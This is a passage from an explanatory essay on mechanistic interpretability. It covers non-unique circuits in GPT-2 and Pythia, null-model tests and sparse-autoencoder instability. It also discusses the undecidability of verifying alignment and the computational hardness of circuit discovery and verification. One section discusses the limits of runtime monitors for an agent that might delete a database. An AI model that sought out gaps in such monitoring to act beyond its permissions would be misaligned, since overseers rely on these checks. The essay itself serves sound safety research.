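More tests of this kind can rule out explanations but never add any. Researchers still have to find the tests that distinguish the candidates, and in a large network a second path may operate only in some contexts. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability, lists the assumptions that researchers make when they replace activations. One is that the chosen components account for every causal path. *Position* notes that the paper that described the best-known circuit in GPT-2 did not state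 this assumption.

### Circuits in language models

That circuit completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to" with the name "Anna". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does this task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Each search found a circuit that chose the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96. After twenty such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

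Another of their results suggests that the two circuits are not just a larger version of neurons A and B. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what a coin toss would give, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit can do the task alone, but it doesn't take over when the first is gone. Chen and colleagues describe such circuits as alternative mechanisms that are already active when the model runs normally. That seems too strong, since a circuit can work in isolation without the model relying on it. Their measure of accuracy was also lenient, because a circuit only had to score the right name above the wrong one.

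Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also compute different things. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family made for research. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After seeing A B C D and some unrelated words, the model should follow a second A B C with D. They kept this task fixed and varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They took three samples for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

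The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared 36.6% of their combined connections on average. Two circuits from separate samples of the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the difference had little to do with word frequency.

The team then added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to a core common to all conditions. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band, depending on the model. This suggests the connections were not specialised, since specialised connections should mainly have helped with their own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that the model could use activations from one band in place of those from another.

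The negative result could mean only that the tests were too weak. To check, the team trained small transformers to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing. In six models, removing components confirmed that the rules used different parts, and the tests from the main experiment also detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, as well as any specialisation at particular word positions or inside a component.

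Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that one mechanism has many circuits. Part of this disagreement is about whether "mechanism" means a set of connections or a computation. The Pythia results suggest that the exact list of connections can be partly arbitrary even when the computation is the same. That would make ambiguity about the connections fairly harmless, but the results don't settle which algorithm the models use to copy.

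### Groups of neurons that change an answer

In Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but when 18 neurons related to the film are removed, it answers "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons has little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary, using three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

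The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, which in this example is identifying the main character, Simba. This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

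In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough (3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B). This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test. A natural explanation is that many different small changes can flip an answer that is already close to changing. If so, separate subsets that each work aren't necessarily duplicate mechanisms. Failing to find a second subset doesn't show that the first is unique either, because Yavuz looked only among 12 neurons chosen in advance.

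### Finding any algorithm in any network

The XOR experiment placed each intermediate value in its own neurons. In larger networks, where information is spread over many neurons, researchers usually transform the activations before swapping values. For example, they might rotate the activation space so they can swap the value along a direction instead of the value of a neuron. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task if the transformation can be any reversible function.

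The result depends mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. The activations therefore identify the input, and a flexible enough transformation can map them to the value that any given algorithm would have at that step. The second is that, from every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output. After an interchange intervention, the transformation can therefore pick activations that make the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but the transformation has carried out the algorithm's computation.

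The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. In practice, the last assumption wasn't needed. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible transformations on untrained Pythia models with random weights and reached 100% IIA on the task of choosing the right name. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

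A proof that a transformation exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it. On a task about comparing pairs of vectors, one algorithm stayed at about 50% IIA with every transformation tried, probably because even the most flexible one was too small. A transformation trained on one set of names also failed on different names, because it had fitted the examples without capturing how the model handles names in general.

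The theorem doesn't apply if the transformation is restricted to linear functions, such as rotations. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear transformations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. This makes the linear results more believable. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found small recurrent networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a linear search can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and removing the restriction allows false matches.

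Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They accept that a network with a contrived transformation implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this explains much. They think a good explanation also predicts what will happen in new cases. If a child uses a general method to tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, she should still manage when the pictures show arrows instead of faces. By this standard, the transformation that failed on new names is a poor explanation, however well it scored on the old ones. The standard doesn't guarantee a single explanation, but it gives researchers a reason to prefer some transformations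 without assuming linearity.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits a rival equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of two versions of classical mechanics. For a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, Lagrangian mechanics starts from position $x$ and velocity $v$, and Hamiltonian mechanics from position and momentum $p$:

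$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2.$$

The Lagrangian version determines the weight's whole path at once, by a condition on the total of $L$ over time. The Hamiltonian version describes how position and momentum change from each moment to the next. Both lead to the same equation of motion, $m\ddot{x} = -kx$, so no measurement of the weight can favour one over the other.

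This model is misleading for many of the cases above. The circuit containing only A and the one containing only B make different predictions about what happens if someone forces A to be 1, and anyone with the weights can run that test to decide between them. Physicists can also translate the two versions of mechanics into each other, so it matters little which one they use.

The comparison works better for descriptions at different levels of abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level, and that every circuit is trivially a faithful interpretation of itself. If several descriptions are accurate, no experiment can show which level is correct. Researchers can choose the level that suits their purpose, as Williams and colleagues recommend for lists of features.

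### Is a useful explanation enough?

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interventions on a direction in activation space. Critics warned that these interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed prediction and control.

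Whether the pragmatic response is enough depends on the goal. Someone who knows only about A can make the network in the two-neuron example output 1, but if they try to prevent that output by deleting A, nothing changes. Explanations that are equally useful on the tested inputs can also disagree about a new input. The pragmatic response therefore works for a stated use that someone has tested, but it doesn't justify calling an explanation *the* mechanism.

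### Stricter causal criteria

Another response is to set stricter requirements for explanations, and Chen and colleagues have some evidence that this helps. When a search method only required circuits to get the right name, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When it required them to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%. But Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter requirement keeps connections that support the model's output in general and have little to do with choosing a name. If so, the circuits would be more alike without being better explanations of the task.

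Both XOR algorithms perfectly passed interchange interventions, which are already a fairly strict criterion. Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. In the two-neuron example, the strict test left only one explanation, which was the whole network. This may be a general problem, because stricter requirements let an explanation leave out less, which brings it closer to being as long and unreadable as the network itself.

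Some criteria guarantee a unique answer by definition. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes one from computational mechanics, which groups all past states of a system that lead to the same predictions about its future. The resulting summary is the smallest that predicts as well as the full history. If the only thing to predict is the output of an XOR network that receives both bits at once, the smallest summary is the output bit itself, which is unique but does not show how the network computed it. The paper also warns that existing causal criteria are hard to apply to complex systems with random behaviour.

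### Several criteria together

Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues, who borrow from neuroscience the idea of testing an explanation at several levels and against several criteria. An explanation that passes many different tests deserves more trust only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed at least one.

Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a group of neurons can pass several tests without any sign that it holds information about the specific answer. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly, and the group had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations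 with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the model's preference. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris. The other tests couldn't have revealed this, because a constant signal that the model depends on for every answer would pass them too.

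## How much of an explanation comes from the method?

Researchers can check whether a test would reject a wrong explanation by running it on a case where they know there is nothing to find, which statisticians call a null model. For a neural network, this is often a copy with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method gives an equally readable explanation of the copy, its explanation of the original may come from the method or the input text rather than from anything the network learned.

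*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Researchers check whether a simplified model of a physical system can predict its own future states. A "model" that describes every state as zero can predict zero each time, and its predictions will always match its own descriptions. This model passed the check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only for a numerical reason. It contains no information about any of the systems, and more data would not have revealed this.

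### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into small cubes, and the analysis tested each one separately. If each of 50,000 cubes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass even with no brain activity. The usual remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

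*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists methods that give plausible results on random networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's output, can still look plausible after someone randomises the weights. Probes can read information from randomised activations with surprising accuracy. The paper also lists sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, and the flexible transformations that Sutter and colleagues used to match an algorithm to untrained Pythia models.

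But a random network, unlike a dead fish, preserves much of the information in the text it is given. A probe that separates positive film reviews from negative ones using a random network's activations may be detecting something real, such as the traces left by words like "awful". Its success would not show that the network had learned about sentiment.

### Twenty random copies of BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a test that separates what training adds from what was there anyway. The team ran 1,000 sentences from film reviews through BERT and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative reviews and measured its accuracy on sentences it had not seen. They then gave BERT new random weights and repeated the whole procedure, until they had results from 20 random networks. Finally, they counted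 how many of these had done at least as well as the trained network:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}.$$

Here $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network, $T_b$ is its accuracy on random network $b$, and $B$ is 20. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of 21 draws from the same pool, and would have the highest accuracy one time in 21. The smallest possible $p$ is therefore $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is significant only if the probe is more accurate on the trained network than on all 20 random ones.

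Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a single random network that did as well would be enough to produce this result, and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. When the team probed for parts of speech instead, the middle layers did beat the random networks.

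Twenty random networks are too few to test all twelve of BERT's layers, though. Testing each layer at 0.05 creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon scan, on a smaller scale. The simplest correction divides the threshold by twelve, and $p$ can't get that low with fewer than 239 random networks.

The meaning of a positive result also depends on the null model. Shuffling the labels "positive" and "negative" tests whether the probe has found any relation between activations and sentiment, while randomising the weights tests whether training mattered. For a probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places, the team kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors already contained some geographic information, but the probe was still more accurate on the trained network's final layers than on the randomised ones,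 so the trained layers had added more.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a very low bar" and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will score its errors. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest expected error,

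$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen mix $\mu$, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives, and $D$ measures the difference.

For the redundant neurons A and B, several circuits tie for the lowest error when researchers ask only about ordinary inputs. Asking about interventions as well breaks the tie. Researchers can ask only a sample of the possible questions, so they should also report the range of explanations that fit about equally well, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

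The proposal makes the choice of questions explicit, but researchers still have to make that choice, and a narrow confidence interval is not useful if nobody needed those questions answered. Analytic choices also matter, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence for circuits is not robust to defensible changes to the analysis.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

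Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. One of these kept the trained word vectors, and the other replaced them too. As a control, they fed the trained model new random noise in place of each word, even when a word repeated.

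Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described 100 features from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage had activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored near chance. In many settings, the SAEs also rebuilt the activations of both versions about equally well. The problem was less severe in small models, where the random versions scored lower. An earlier Anthropic study had found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

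The trained and random models did differ on another measure. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens that activated it, which is zero if the feature responds to one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, because their features responded to one or a few tokens. A description like "the word *watermelon*" is easy to write and check, which may be why random models scored so well. But high entropy alone doesn't mean that features are abstract, because the noise control had high entropy too.

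Heap and colleagues have two hypotheses about why SAEs find readable features in a random network. One is that language is already a sparse mixture, since most words and topics are absent from any given text, and random layers preserve this. Suppose an input $x$ is a sparse mixture $Dz$, as in an SAE, plus noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

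The same sparse $z$ is still present, but along new directions that an SAE may be able to find. The other hypothesis is that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs. In a toy experiment, the team fed structureless noise into a small random network, and SAEs could represent its outputs almost as sparsely as those it produced from sparse inputs. The team left open which effect matters more in transformers.

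### Partly random autoencoders

A null model can also keep the trained network and limit what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a looser version, they let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The main result is that such SAEs nearly match fully trained ones, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

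However, the looser version allows more freedom than it seems. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, so these SAEs can learn a lot. When the team fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. In one SAE design, the share of variance explained fell from 85% to 58%.

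Even then, concept detection barely got worse. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, which is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent.

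### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE's features belonged only to the network, training the SAE again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired up features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that read the two features from the activations and between the directions that write them back.

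By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these were still readable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words.

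The disagreement depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and found that an older type, which penalises the total activity of its features, was more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many SAEs on GPT-2 to measure the trade-off between stability and variance explained. In TopK SAEs, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. In the older type, the shares were 81% and 0.3%, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

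These figures look better than 30% or 42%, but they come from smaller SAEs and a looser definition of a match, which compares only the directions used to write features back.

Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they activate. Many unstable features responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor". They also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same flat field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. The team reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while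 the other 80 reappeared almost every time. This shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

A researcher may therefore be justified in saying that a network uses some region of its activation space, even when the features found there depend on the random seed.

### Is the score at fault?

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average readability score is poor evidence that an SAE has succeeded. They don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues also criticize evaluation methods. Heap and colleagues originally titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the revised title focuses more on the metrics.

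The best support for this reply comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who also trained SAEs on a random GPT-2. Some of its features still got high readability scores, but few reappeared across seeds, whereas the trained network produced a large stable set. So the trained network contained structure that the random one lacked and that the readability score didn't detect. Stability doesn't prove that features are correct either, because SAEs trained the same way may share a bias.

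Some scores offered as evidence for a claim don't depend on whether the claim is true. For example, researchers sometimes support a proposed map from one network's activations to another's by measuring how similar the two sets of activations are overall. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* points out that randomly rotating the map ruins it but leaves this measure unchanged. The paper also reports a better test, which changes an activation in one network, uses the map to make the corresponding change in the other, and compares the effects on the outputs. In all four Pythia set-ups, the genuine map passed this test and every false map tested failed it.

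Even with a better score, a method can reject every null model and still attach wrong labels. In another experiment from the same paper, the team labelled each SAE feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features, including random directions, failed this test. The team then removed the accepted features one at a time, on fresh text, and checked whether predictions of the labelled token got worse by more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The labels clearly carry information, but more than half lacked causal support. Some of those may still be right, since other features can compensate when one is missing.

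*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares all this to the replication crisis in psychology, where false positives led to reforms such as registering analyses in advance. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) had already argued that doubts about current methods are a reason to find better ones, and that critics should judge claims one by one instead of dismissing the field. He wrote that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, whose difficulty has not deterred biologists. He conceded that he could not yet point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety.

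His argument is a good reason to continue the research, but it isn't evidence that any particular explanation is right. The access he describes makes null models easy to build, since anyone with the weights can randomise a copy in moments. However, training another SAE on that copy takes about as much compute as training the first.

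## Which questions about a network are too costly to answer?

Some questions about a network take far more computation to answer than training another SAE. Writers on AI safety often argue that no amount of computation could answer the most important ones, and they usually cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as "never prints the password". No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

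Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P without printing anything and then prints the password. It prints the password only if P finishes, so anyone who could tell whether it prints the password could also tell whether P finishes.

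Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that alignment is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every AI model whether it is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any Turing-complete system, one that could run any program given enough memory. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, traces the core of a similar argument by Alfonseca and colleagues to Rice as well.

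### What Rice's theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but someone examining one network doesn't need that. *Design, implement and verify*, a LessWrong post, objects that the argument "proves too much", because it also applies to the property "adds 2 numbers". No procedure can recognise every program that adds, yet programmers write adders and prove that they work. Melo and colleagues similarly say of their own result that engineers could still build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. This is less helpful for interpretability, because nobody assembles a trained network from proved parts.

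The theorem also covers only the function a program computes, not the procedure it uses. *Rice's theorem*, an explanatory page on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of whether a machine halts within five steps, which anyone can check by running it for five steps. Whether a network uses one XOR algorithm or the other is a question about procedure, so Rice's theorem doesn't establish whether it is decidable.

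Partial answers are possible too. A search through a program's inputs can find an input that makes it print the password if one exists, but may run forever if none does. A checker can also return "don't know" for some programs and treat them all as unsafe.

Unlike an arbitrary program, a transformer with fixed weights and a maximum input length takes a known number of steps on each pass through its layers and has finitely many possible inputs, so someone could in principle try them all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to extend its argument to finite hardware. But the theorem is about all finite structures taken together, of which there are infinitely many, so it doesn't cover a single machine of a stated size.

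Testing a network on every possible input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of twenty tokens. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about $10^{76}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. For texts of 1,000 tokens, which are still short, the number of possibilities has 4,699 digits.

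Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when a model has memory that can grow without limit. An agent that can write files and run code without a time limit can run any program, so whether it ever deletes a database may depend on whether some other program ever finishes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 result that monitoring such a system as it runs doesn't avoid the problem, because no procedure can always tell during the run whether an action will cause harm.

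Real computers have finite memory, so a deterministic agent cut off from the outside world must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. But a gigabyte of memory has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, so a repeat could take far too long to wait for. Setting a time limit is more useful. Running a particular simulation for a thousand steps shows whether the agent deletes the database within that limit. A monitor can also block every action it can't verify, but it will block many harmless ones too.

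### Hard in the worst case

For a network with a bounded input, the obstacle is therefore computing time, and a clever method might need far fewer steps than trying every input. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of size $n$ in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. If $n$ is 100, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

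NP is the family of problems for which a proposed answer can be checked quickly. For many of them, nobody knows a quick way to find an answer. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but this is a conjecture (P ≠ NP), and the hardness results below depend on it or on similar conjectures.

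In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that a basic question about neural networks is NP-complete. The question is whether any input within a given range leads to an output that someone has defined as unsafe. Their networks used ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, and such neurons can imitate logic. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y - z)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and otherwise 0, so it computes OR. Neurons can compute AND and NOT in similar ways. Anyone can therefore turn a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. A fast way to tell whether this network ever outputs 1 would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability.

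If the conjecture is right, every verification method is slow on some networks, though others may still be quick to verify. The proof uses networks built to encode difficult formulas, and training may rarely produce anything like them.

### Which circuits can anyone find?

Section 1 gave the example of the $2^{144}$ groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, but left open whether a cleverer search could find the smallest group that works. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this kind of question for multilayer perceptrons, treating a circuit as a set of neurons. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's output without the other neurons. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or equivalent.

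| Question | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Which sufficient circuit has at most $k$ neurons? | hard | harder still |
| Which $k$ or fewer neurons change the output when removed? | hard | hard |
| Which $k$ or fewer neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | hard | hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given group? | hard, unless the group is small | hard, unless the group and the input are small |
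| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron it can't do without? | tractable | open |
| Which neurons activate strongly on one list of inputs and weakly on another? | tractable | open |

The first question is harder when asked about every input, because even checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it fails on none of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it.

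Limiting the network's depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights or the size of the circuit does not make the search for sufficient circuits tractable. Such a limit would help if the running time grew steeply only with the limited quantity. For example, a method that took $2^{\text{layers}}$ times as long as running the network would be practical for a shallow network.

Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help either, because no efficient method can guarantee one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user asks for. This also applies to methods that use chance or that may fail on a few cases. However, these results only cover approximations of the circuit's size. The team left for future work circuits that only roughly match the network's output, which researchers often accept.

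The tractable search for a circuit with one essential neuron works by repeated halving, and it also works for attention heads. Suppose GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name but fails when all 144 heads are off. A researcher lists the heads in some order and keeps only the first 72 on. If the network still gives the right name, she tries the first 36, and if it doesn't, she tries the first 108. After about eight tests she has found a number $m$ such that the first $m$ heads are enough and the first $m-1$ are not. The first $m$ heads therefore form a circuit in which head $m$ is essential, though dozens of the others may do nothing.

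Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods do something similar. A 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time when doing so barely changes the network's behaviour. It runs too fast to solve the hard problems in general, but it suits the easier one. That would explain why the circuits it finds are interesting but often larger than necessary.

In a 2024 paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, the same three researchers had already criticised the belief that complete access to a network is a shortcut to understanding it. Access removes measurement error, but someone who can read every weight still has to search through the combinations.

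None of this proves that circuits are hard to find in the networks people train. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise, partly because search methods give such variable results. That variability is weak evidence that the search is hard. The twenty searches of GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* gave different circuits because many circuits met the criterion, and having many acceptable answers should make it easier to find one, though finding the smallest could still be hard.

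### Circuits with a proof attached

Verification programs have improved since 2017, and Katz has helped apply them to circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) fed the same image to a full network and a copy of a circuit from it. They then used a verifier to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every image that differs from the original by at most a set amount. There are infinitely many such images, so testing them one at a time could not prove this.

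The team started from the whole network and removed one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier could prove that the circuit still matched. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked each removal only on sample images. They used small image classifiers that researchers use to compare verifiers, and repeated the search on 100 batches of images for each classifier. The components were neurons in the handwritten-digit classifier and larger units called convolutional filters in the others.

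| Images | Robust circuits, by sampling | Robust circuits, by proof | Average size, sampling / proof | Average time, sampling / proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
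| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

A circuit of roughly the same size can come with a much stronger guarantee, but finding it takes thousands of times as long. The guarantee also covers only images close to the chosen ones.

A second experiment dealt with the activations outside the circuit, which researchers usually replace with zeros or averages. A circuit found this way may work only with those values. Hadad and colleagues found circuits that provably work for any values the outside activations can take as the input varies within a set range. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test, depending on the classifier and the method. For the classifier of everyday objects, the search with proofs took 90 minutes on average.

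The team also proved results about circuit size. A circuit can be larger than necessary even if removing any single part breaks it. Suppose three parts output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, leaving $x_2$. Removing any one part changes the result, but removing both copies of $x_1$ does not.

Hadad and colleagues tested how small a circuit could be by looking for groups of up to three components whose removal always broke the circuit's match with the full network. Every working circuit must include at least one component from each such group, which sets a minimum size. In some runs, they had already found a circuit of that size, so no smaller one exists. The general problem is NP-hard, but these cases were solvable. The verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

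### Is running the network the only way to predict it?

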